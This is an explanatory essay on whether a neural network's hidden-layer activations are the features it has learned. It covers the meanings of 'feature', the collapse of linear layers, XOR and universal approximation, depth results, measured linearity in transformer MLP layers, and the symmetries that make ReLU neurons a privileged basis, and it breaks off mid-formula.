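# Whether a hidden layer's activations are the features it has learned

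## What a hidden layer outputs, and three meanings of "feature"

An artificial neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes a new list to the next. The first list is the input, such as the pixels of an image or a numerical code for some text, and the last is the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Nobody specifies what their numbers should stand for. Training adjusts the network until its answers are right, and the hidden layers' numbers are whatever results from that process. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers mean. Much of it assumes that a hidden layer's outputs are the features the layer has learned, so that a researcher can find out what a network has learned by examining those outputs one at a time.

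Whether a hidden layer's activations are the features it has learned depends on what "feature" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways. Under one of these meanings the claim is true by definition, which probably explains some of its appeal.

### One layer, with numbers

A standard hidden layer computes

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming list of numbers (a vector), $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a list of constants called biases, and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The designer chooses $f$, and training determines $W$ and $b$. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), each unit already took a weighted sum of its inputs and applied a nonlinear function to it.

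Feucht and Bau's teaching notes, *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), work through an example with three inputs, three neurons and no biases. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its weighted sum is 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6, or about 0.67. The other two neurons' weights give sums of 1.57 and −3.02. ReLU keeps the two positive sums and replaces the negative one with zero, so the layer outputs (0.67, 1.57, 0).

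The weighted sum plus bias is the neuron's *pre-activation*, and the output of $f$ is its *post-activation*. "Activation" on its own means the post-activation, though older papers vary. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) uses it for the pre-activation and explains this in a footnote. Under ReLU, pre-activations of −3.02 and −0.01 both give a post-activation of zero, and the next layer receives only that zero.

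A *neuron* is one coordinate of the post-activation vector. A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) define a direction, and the layer's output in the example has the value 1.12 along it. The weights (1, 0, 0) define another, which is the first neuron. So every neuron is a direction, but a layer has infinitely many directions and only one neuron per coordinate.

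### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network, the standard design for images through the 2010s, slides the same small set of weights (a filter) across the whole picture, so each filter produces a grid of post-activations instead of a single number. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose first layer applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, to a 224 by 224 image. The layer then passes the results through ReLU, shrinks each grid by keeping local maxima, and evens out the contrast, which leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55. Such a grid is usually called a "feature map", so the standard term already describes activations as features. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole grid a neuron, while others call it a channel and keep "neuron" for a single position in it. All positions in a grid share one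 set of weights, which is a good reason to count the whole channel as one neuron.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a different layout. For each token (a word or piece of a word) a vector called the *residual stream* runs through the entire network, and each component adds its output to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one block as two such additions. An attention module, which moves information between tokens, adds its result first. Then the *MLP layer* adds

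$$W_2\, f(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $x$ is now the residual stream. The matrix $W_1$ expands $x$ into a much longer vector, $f$ acts on that vector number by number, and $W_2$ projects the result back down. The long vector in the middle holds the post-activations, and its coordinates are the neurons. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense, since no nonlinearity acts on them one by one.

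*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, writes the projection back down as a sum with one term per neuron. Each term is the neuron's activation times a fixed vector, which is that neuron's row of the output matrix. A neuron's contribution therefore always lies along the same line, and its activation scales that contribution.

Most recent language models complicate this slightly. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single projection and nonlinearity with a product of two projections, only one of which goes through the nonlinearity:

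$$h = f(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all use a version called SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Its $f$ is Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies a number by its sigmoid. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that each neuron then has three weight vectors, two that take numbers from the residual stream and one that adds to it. The output matrix multiplies the whole product, so the neuron's activation is that product, which is also how *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines it.

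A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's is never negative. Suppose a gated neuron's gate projection is 2 and its other projection is −1.5. Swish turns the 2 into 1.76, so the activation is −2.64. If the other projection were +1.5, the activation would be +2.64. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) counts each gated neuron as two features, one per sign. Large positive activations occur for inputs along the sum of the neuron's two incoming weight vectors, and large negative ones for inputs along their difference. These two directions are nearly at right angles. So testing whether each neuron in a modern language model is one feature first requires a convention for handling signs.

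### Three senses of the word

Engineers have long used "feature" for any number that they give to a learning algorithm. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, treat "data representation" and "features" as the same thing. Applied to a hidden layer, this gives the *readout sense*, in which a feature is any coordinate of the vector that the next layer combines linearly. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the post-activations, so every post-activation is a feature by definition, even in an untrained network with random weights.

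In the *concept sense*, a feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog's face" or "is in German", that a person can name and that some internal quantity tracks. People also use the word for the quantity itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the two with a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind, calling the internal component the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. The premise is a claim about vehicles, namely that neurons carry the contents. A complete list of what a network represents could leave open whether that claim is true.

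In the *computational sense*, a feature is a variable that the network's later computation uses as a unit, and it may have no name. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AlphaFold, the protein-folding system. If AlphaFold found a chemical structure that helps to predict folding, it would be strange to deny that the structure is a feature just because people didn't understand it at first. Conversely, a neuron that responds only to dogs is a feature in the concept sense, but if its outgoing weights are all zero, it has no effect on the rest of the network. The usual way to check whether the network uses a neuron is *ablation*, which means replacing the neuron's value with zero or its average and seeing how the output changes.

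Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction about evidence. If a layer's activations predict when a language model will refuse a request, this shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of a representation a feature and treat its meaning as a separate, empirical question. Barez and colleagues combine the concept and computational senses by requiring a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it.

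In both of these senses the premise is an empirical claim, and it could hold in one and fail in the other.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" was too broad, since it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". "A property humans understand" would exclude properties that a model such as AlphaFold might use but humans don't understand. They used a third definition, that a feature is a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, and admitted that it is slightly circular. By this definition, every feature gets a neuron in a large enough network, so the only open question about the premise is whether any actual network is large enough.

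There is one more usage to watch for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a layer's activations, to rewrite them as

$$h \approx s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \dots$$

The $d$'s are fixed directions from a large learned dictionary, and only a few of the coefficients $s$ are nonzero for any given input. Many recent papers, including *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), use "feature" to mean an SAE unit. In that usage, "neurons are not features" is also true by definition and equally uninformative. A *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE, imitates an MLP layer's whole input-output map using a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that the MLP layer is itself a narrow transcoder if you keep only its largest activations. Neurons can therefore be compared with learned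 dictionaries on fairly equal terms.

### Where the premise came from

People used to design computer vision features by hand. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) described small regions of a picture by how much edge they contained at each orientation, then gave those measurements to a linear classifier that decided whether the picture showed a person. Each number had a known meaning because the designers had chosen what it would measure.

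The idea that a network could find such quantities for itself is older. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in 1986 that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". They trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, using facts of the form "person, relationship, person". Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, and these fed six hidden units. After training, one of the six mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded which generation a person belonged to, and another encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties was explicit in the input. The network trained on 100 of the 104 facts and got the other four right. Each neuron seems to represent one feature, although the same paper also describes the six units as encoding people in "distributed patterns of activity".

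By 2012 the ambition had become a research programme. Bengio and colleagues wrote that designing features by hand was laborious, and they hoped that learning algorithms would disentangle the explanatory factors behind the data. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, described a disentangled representation as one from which a linear transformation can recover a factor, ideally using only a few of the representation's elements. This is close to one feature per neuron, though Bengio presented it as a goal rather than a description of existing networks.

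Meanwhile, hidden layers were proving useful as off-the-shelf features. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a convolutional network on the ImageNet photo collection, froze its weights, and used the activations of a late hidden layer to describe new images. A linear classifier trained on these activations, with 30 training images per category, reached 86.9% accuracy on the Caltech-101 object benchmark, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-engineered feature. The result encouraged people to call activations features, but it supports only the readout sense of the word. A linear classifier can do as well on a rotated copy of the same vector, in which every coordinate is a mixture of the old neurons, so its accuracy doesn't show that any single neuron means anything.

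The evidence about single neurons came from finding what activates them strongly. Erhan and colleagues searched for the input, of a fixed overall size, that maximises one unit's activation. They started from nine random images, and most searches ended at roughly the same pattern, so they concluded that interpretation "is possible at the unit level". Zeiler and Fergus visualised the nine strongest activations of a feature map and showed them next to the image patches that caused them. One map's patches seemed to have little in common, but the visualisations highlighted the grass in the background.

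Hand-built features are often easy to interpret one by one, and researchers had come to interpret hidden units the same way. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote that this makes the "implicit assumption" that the units "form a distinguished basis which is particularly useful for extracting semantic information". They doubted this assumption because they found that random directions looked just as meaningful as individual units.

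### A strong form, a weaker form, and "learned"

The strong form of the premise is that each neuron is one learned feature. This requires each neuron to be *monosemantic*, meaning that it responds to only one concept. It fails where a neuron is *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated concepts, or where a single feature is spread over many neurons, even if each of those neurons seems to respond to only one concept.

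The weaker form is that features are directions among the post-activations, which may or may not coincide with neurons. Elhage and colleagues write it as

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Here $x_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $W_i$ is its direction. The strong form adds that every $W_i$ has a single non-zero entry. In a halfway case, each $W_i$ has only a few non-zero entries. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes the weaker form in its definition of "feature", but that form could be false. Barez and colleagues mention concepts that models seem to encode as low-dimensional curved surfaces, which no single direction captures.

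A *privileged basis* is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from others, which makes features more likely to align with neurons. *Superposition* is the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, using slightly overlapping directions. This rules out the strong form but not the weaker one. Neither idea has settled the matter for language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that concepts need not align with neurons, but report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs provide.

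A feature is learned only if training produced it. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that the "feature analysers" in 1960s perceptrons learned nothing, because their designers fixed the connections by hand. A network's architecture can also make a unit respond to a property without training. A convolutional filter with random weights responds to local patches because it has no access to anything else. The data can have the same effect, since a neuron with random positive weights will track brightness in any collection of photographs. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automated interpretability scores were high even for random structure. A neuron that responds neatly to some property is therefore not necessarily a learned feature, and the obvious control is the same network before training. Zeiler and Fergus partly examined this by following their feature maps through training. The lower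 layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper ones took 40 to 50.

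## Why depth adds nothing without a nonlinearity

Textbooks usually justify the nonlinearity in a hidden layer with a short proof that, without it, a stack of layers computes nothing that a single layer couldn't. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the layer's activations are the features it has learned. It is easy to infer that they are, because if a hidden layer gets its power from the nonlinearity, then the nonlinearity's outputs seem to be the useful things the layer has learned.

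### How linear layers collapse

An affine function multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Removing $f$ from a network with one hidden layer leaves one affine function inside another:

$$W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2)$$

The right-hand side is a single affine layer with weights $W_2W_1$ and biases $W_2b_1 + b_2$. Further layers merge with it in the same way, so a hundred linear layers are equivalent to one. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) applies the same algebra to a transformer's MLP layer. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the residual stream has 768 coordinates and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, so an MLP layer's two matrices hold about 4.7 million weights. Without the nonlinearity, one matrix of about 590,000 weights could replace them.

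Adding linear layers never expands the set of functions a network can compute, and it can shrink that set. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors. Suppose a linear network passes 784 pixels through a hidden layer of 3 neurons to 10 outputs. The merged matrix has 10 rows and 784 columns, but its rank is at most 3, whereas a direct layer from pixels to outputs could have rank 10.

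### XOR, solved twice

The exclusive-or function (XOR) of two binary inputs equals 1 when exactly one input is 1. No affine function computes it. If $g(x_1, x_2) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, then

$$g(0,0) + g(1,1) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b = g(0,1) + g(1,0)$$

For XOR, the left side would have to be 0 and the right side 2. Thresholding the output doesn't help, because $g$ would have to be positive at (0,1) and (1,0) and zero or negative at the other two inputs, which the equation also rules out. The least-squares affine fit outputs ½ for every input.

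Two hidden ReLU neurons are enough to solve the problem. The usual solution comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, whose example Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reproduce in their lecture slides. It works by counting the ones:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

Another solution compares the inputs with each other:

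$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

| Input | XOR | Hidden layer, counting network | Hidden layer, comparing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

In both networks, the hidden layer maps the four inputs to points where an affine readout gives the right answers. The counting network sends (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, while the comparing network keeps them apart and merges (0,0) with (1,1). Every neuron is easy to interpret. In the counting network, $h_1$ is the number of inputs that are on and $h_2$ detects that both are. In the comparing network, each neuron detects that one particular input is on without the other. The two networks give the same four answers with different features, so the hidden activations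 depend on the particular network and can't be worked out from the task alone.

Even the complete function a network computes does not determine its hidden layer. The counting and comparing networks don't show this, because they compute different functions that agree at four points. At (0.5, 0.5), the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. But Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, change a hidden layer while keeping the function exactly the same. They do it by duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or by adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. These changes are rather trivial, but networks can also compute the same function in substantially different ways.

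### What one hidden layer can do

With enough neurons, a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved this under very weak conditions. Take an activation function $f$ that is locally bounded and piecewise continuous, and consider all networks of the form

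$$\beta_1 f(w_1 \cdot x - \theta_1) + \dots + \beta_k f(w_k \cdot x - \theta_k)$$

with any number of neurons $k$. These networks can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy on any closed and bounded region if and only if $f$ is not a polynomial.

The proof of the "only if" half is short and generalises the collapse of linear layers. If $f$ is a polynomial of degree $d$, then each neuron's output is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in the inputs, and so is any weighted sum of those outputs, however wide the layer is. A linear activation has $d = 1$ and squaring has $d = 2$. One squaring neuron can solve XOR, since $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ gives all four answers, but a single layer of squaring neurons can only produce polynomials up to degree two. A second layer would reach degree four, so depth adds something in this case. A nonlinearity can therefore be enough to solve a particular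 task and to make depth useful without making one hidden layer universal.

For the other half, suppose first that $f$ is smooth and the input is a single number. The difference between two neurons with slightly different weights, divided by the difference in weight, is a small network. Its limit is the derivative of $f(wx + \theta)$ with respect to $w$. Differentiating $n$ times and setting $w = 0$ gives $x^n$ times the $n$-th derivative of $f$ at $\theta$. Because $f$ isn't a polynomial, some $\theta$ makes that derivative non-zero, so the network can approximate every power of $x$, and therefore every polynomial and continuous function. Leshno and colleagues extend the result to activation functions that aren't smooth by averaging $f$ over small shifts, and to many inputs by adding up functions of single directions.

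The biases (the thresholds $\theta$) matter too. Sine is not a polynomial, but sine neurons without biases can produce only odd functions, so they cannot approximate a cosine around zero.

The construction in this proof shows how little a neuron in a universal approximator needs to mean. To produce $x^2$, it uses

$$\frac{f(\theta + \epsilon x) - 2f(\theta) + f(\theta - \epsilon x)}{\epsilon^2} \approx f''(\theta)\,x^2$$

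for a small number $\epsilon$. One of the three neurons is constant, and the other two are almost straight lines in $x$. The square appears only when the readout magnifies their tiny differences, by a factor of 10,000 if $\epsilon$ is 0.01. No single neuron tracks $x^2$, although the network computes it. Trained networks probably don't look like this, and Leshno and colleagues make clear that their paper doesn't concern learning. But the theorem covers this network as well as any tidier one, so it can't be evidence that individual neurons are features.

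### What depth buys

The universal approximation theorem puts no limit on the number of neurons, and for some functions depth reduces that number enormously. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, shows this with the tent map, which on the interval from 0 to 1 is

$$m(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

The map $m$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. (Telgarsky wraps it in another ReLU, which changes nothing inside the interval.) *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the map's outputs also lie between 0 and 1, so they are valid inputs for another copy. The map stretches each half of the interval over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the composition $m(m(x))$ has a complete tent over each half, with four straight pieces in total.

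Each further composition doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten compositions give 1,024 pieces using ten layers of two neurons, or 20 neurons. In a network with one hidden layer and a single number as input, each ReLU neuron bends the output at one point at most, so making the 1,023 bends between those pieces takes at least 1,023 neurons. About that many are enough, since *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) shows that any such function with $K$ pieces can be written using $K-1$ ReLU neurons and a linear term.

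The deep version computes $m(x)$ and reuses it. In the first hidden layer, $m(x)$ is a direction, with weight 2 on the first neuron, which just outputs $x$, and −4 on the second. In the next layer, $m(x)$ is the activation of a single neuron, because ReLU leaves it unchanged. So even in this simple network, whether a neuron carries the variable that later computation uses depends on the layer.

Telgarsky's general theorem also covers approximation. For every whole number $k$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ nodes that differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from any ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ nodes. The gap arises because adding neurons to a layer adds oscillations, whereas composing layers multiplies them. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the advantage to composition and not to high-dimensional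 geometry. Telgarsky also proved that the advantage is limited. A network of any given size and depth does badly on most random labellings of a sufficiently large set of points, so depth helps with functions that have the right kind of structure.

With more than one input, the linear pieces become many-sided regions called polytopes, and a ReLU network is affine within each. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes these regions as units of explanation. The paper notes that their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, though there are fewer than one would naively expect.

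### Two hidden layers are enough for exactness

*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) depends on the distinction between approximating a function and reproducing it exactly, which is harder. Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-linear function, and every such function can be computed exactly by a ReLU network. For years nobody knew how many hidden layers were needed to represent all of these functions exactly, with layers of any width.

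This reduces to a question about computing a maximum, since every continuous piecewise-linear function of $n$ inputs can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of $n+1$ affine functions. One ReLU gives the larger of two numbers, as $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Comparing numbers in pairs, then comparing the winners in pairs, gives the maximum of four numbers with two hidden layers and of eight with three. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that no method needs fewer layers. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) disproved this in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where pairwise comparison needs three. In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues showed in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers can reproduce every ReLU network exactly, whatever its depth. One hidden layer is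 not enough, because it cannot compute even the maximum of three numbers.

Using only two hidden layers may require far more neurons. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit two-hidden-layer network for the maximum of $N$ numbers. For three numbers, its layers have 7 and 5 neurons. For ten, the paper's formula gives 56 neurons in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, whereas a tournament needs four hidden layers and a few dozen neurons. The formula gives an upper bound, and much narrower networks with two hidden layers may exist.

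These results are a more convincing reply to the sceptic about XOR than duplicated neurons are. The tournament and Zimmermann's two-layer network give the same output for every input. In the tournament, the hidden layers compute quantities such as "the larger of the first two numbers", which later layers use. The two-layer network adds and subtracts a huge number of terms that cancel until only the maximum remains. The complete function therefore doesn't even determine how many hidden layers a network has, let alone what their neurons compute.

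### How much nonlinearity trained transformers use

A network that contains nonlinearities might still behave almost linearly on realistic inputs. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured this for the MLP layers of three small language models. Whipp used least squares to fit an affine map from each layer's inputs to its outputs on Wikipedia text, then measured how much of the output's variance the map explained on held-out text. In GPT-2, this share ranged from 99.6% in the third MLP layer to 22% in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2, but the share for its second MLP layer is only 45%, compared with 95% for the same layer in GPT-2. So a layer's linearity depends on training and cannot be predicted from the architecture.

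Balogh replaced one MLP layer at a time with an affine map and measured the change in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 in GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by only 1.6 to 2.5%. Replacing the first MLP layer in Pythia-2.8B raised it by 513%.

The middle of the network looks strongly nonlinear in Whipp's measurements of GPT-2 and nearly linear in Balogh's measurements of GPT-2 Medium. This is probably due more to the difference between the two measures than to the difference in model size. The residual stream carries a lot of information past any one MLP layer, so an affine map can miss much of a layer's output without making the prediction much worse.

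The damage accumulates when several layers become linear. Replacing twelve of GPT-2 Medium's 24 MLP layers at once raised perplexity by 246%, and fine-tuning reduced the increase only to 72%. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar result for whole blocks of Mistral 7B. Replacing the last block added 1.71 to the perplexity, and replacing five in sequence added 151. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Even a transformer whose MLP layers were all linear would not collapse into one matrix, because its attention modules are also nonlinear.

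The collapse argument nearly applies to an MLP layer that is close to affine, such as GPT-2's third. One matrix reproduces almost everything that layer's 3,072 neurons jointly contribute on ordinary text, which weakens the case for treating each neuron as a separate unit. But the averages may hide rare exceptions. Balogh found that replacing the MLP in a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium with an affine map barely affected performance on the median token but degraded it considerably on the worst 5% of tokens. A neuron for an uncommon concept could matter only on those tokens.

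### Linear networks with hidden layers

Linear networks with several layers are useless as a way to compute more functions, but theorists study them because they still learn in a nonlinear way. Take the smallest case, $y = w_2w_1x$, and train it to output $x$. The output depends on the product $p = w_2w_1$, so the gradient for each weight contains the other weight. If both weights start out equal and positive, and the inputs have unit variance, gradient descent with small steps follows

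$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)$$

This is an S-shaped curve. Starting from $p = 0.0001$, the product takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and then 2.2 more to reach 0.9. A single weight trained on the same task starts improving at once and slows steadily. If both weights start at zero, training changes neither of them.

Training also has no unique place to end up. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 solves the task, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). In larger linear networks, Braun and colleagues describe this freedom with an arbitrary invertible matrix $Q$:

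$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1}$$

Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the product $W_2W_1$ unchanged. The network gives the same output for every input, but its hidden activations change from $h$ to $Qh$. If one neuron tracked "is an animal" and another tracked "is large", a suitable $Q$ would make them track the sum and the difference instead.

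Braun and colleagues studied a linear network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a solution that performs the task perfectly even though its hidden activations, plotted for all the items, form a picture of an elephant. Requiring the smallest possible weights removes much of the freedom in the hidden activations, because the similarities between items in the hidden layer then depend only on the training data. But the layer can still rotate freely, so the individual neurons remain arbitrary even when the representation as a whole reflects the task.

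They also tried this on a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. They optimised the weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted class in the training set. This is weaker than the linear result because the exact outputs may have changed, and ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce such activations. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately does block most choices of $Q$.

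### The gap in the inference

The collapse proof shows that a hidden layer needs a nonlinearity to add anything to what the network can compute. The premise about features also requires each of the layer's outputs to be a feature, which doesn't follow from the outputs being jointly useful because of the nonlinearity. In the construction for $x^2$, the network needs the nonlinearity, but no neuron represents the quantity the network computes.

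The proof also doesn't show that anything in the hidden layer was learned. Suppose a network has a few dozen ReLU neurons with random weights and biases, and training adjusts only the readout. With that many neurons, the activations on the four XOR inputs will almost certainly be varied enough for some weighted sum to give the right answers. Removing the nonlinearity would make the task impossible again, so the network needs the hidden layer. Its activations are features in the readout sense, but training never changed the weights that produce them.

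## Why a nonlinearity applied neuron by neuron makes single neurons special

In a linear network the neurons are arbitrary, because the next layer can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden layer. Most nonlinearities act on each neuron separately, which removes nearly all of this freedom and makes the neurons a privileged basis. This is probably the best theoretical reason for interpreting neurons rather than arbitrary directions. Deep networks' need for a nonlinearity is a weaker reason, because it doesn't concern individual neurons.

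### Rotating before and after a ReLU

Suppose a layer has two neurons with pre-activations $z = (1, -1)$, and let $R$ be an anticlockwise rotation by 45 degrees:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without a nonlinearity, rotating the layer changes its output from (1, −1) to (1.41, 0), and the next layer can undo this by multiplying by $R^{-1}$. With a ReLU, the order of the two operations matters:

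$$\text{ReLU}(Rz) = (1.41,\ 0), \qquad R\,\text{ReLU}(z) = R\,(1, 0) = (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

This mismatch doesn't settle the question, because the next layer could use a matrix other than $R^{-1}$. But the original layer maps the pre-activations (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) to different outputs, (0, 1) and (0, 0). Rotation turns the same pre-activations into (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and ReLU then maps both to (0, 0). The rotated layer has lost the difference between the two inputs, so no later layer can recover it.

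A penalty during training can also make the axes special. As an alternative to an activation function in their toy models, Elhage and colleagues mention penalising the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but the penalty is 1 for the first and about 1.4 for the second, so training would favour vectors that lie along the axes.

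### The changes that each nonlinearity allows

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes the next layer can undo. For an activation function $f$, they consider every invertible matrix $A$ for which there is another invertible matrix $B$ with

$$f(Az) = B f(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

These matrices $A$ form the *intertwiner group* of $f$. Multiplying a layer's weights and biases by such an $A$, and the next layer's weights by $B^{-1}$, does not change the function the network computes.

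For ReLU, the group contains only matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. To see why, let $z$ be −1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is zero, so $\text{ReLU}(Az)$ must be too. Since $Az$ is minus one column of $A$, that column has no negative entries, and the same holds for every column. Changing the −1 to +1 shows that $B = A$. Now suppose a row of $A$ had two positive entries, $a$ and $b$, so that one new neuron mixed two old ones. If those two old pre-activations are 1 and −1 and the rest are 0, the left-hand side of the equation gives $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ for the new neuron, but the right-hand side gives $a$, which is larger. Each row can therefore have only one positive entry.

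The table lists the groups that Godfrey and colleagues derived for several functions. It also includes tanh, which allows sign flips because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$.

| Activation function | Changes to the pre-activations that the next layer can undo |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reordering, and scaling by positive numbers |
| Sigmoid | Reordering |
| Tanh | Reordering and sign flips |
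| Gaussian bump | Reordering and sign flips |
| $z^d$, with $d$ at least 2 | Reordering, and scaling by any non-zero numbers |

*Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) adds GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, to the functions that allow at most reordering and scaling. But GELU doesn't allow scaling. Doubling a pre-activation of 1 multiplies the output by about 2.3, while doubling one of −1 multiplies it by about 0.29, so no constant factor in the next layer can compensate for both.

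None of these nonlinear functions allows a general rotation. In a ReLU layer with 1,000 neurons, the changes that the next layer can undo have 1,000 adjustable scales, whereas an arbitrary matrix has a million adjustable entries. Godfrey and colleagues also prove that if every member of the ReLU group maps a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, then all the rays lie along neurons' axes. So the symmetries of ReLU are enough to identify the neurons.

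### Arbitrary scales and signs

The size of a ReLU neuron's activation is still partly arbitrary. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger without changing anything the rest of the network computes. So if one ReLU neuron has an activation of 8 and another has 2, the first neuron's feature isn't necessarily more strongly present. The same neuron's activations can be compared across inputs. To compare different neurons, one can multiply each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector, which cancels the arbitrary factor. García-Castellanos and colleagues instead divide each neuron's activation by its standard deviation over a batch of inputs.

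Training often picks out a particular scale anyway. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of the weights, pushes a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights toward equal lengths. If their lengths are 1 and 4, rescaling by $c$ gives a penalty of $c^2 + 16/c^2$, which is smallest at $c = 2$, where both lengths are 2. Godfrey and colleagues note that their theory leaves out such effects.

In the gated neurons of most recent language models, the sign is arbitrary as well. Such a neuron adds the vector

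$$f(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,v$$

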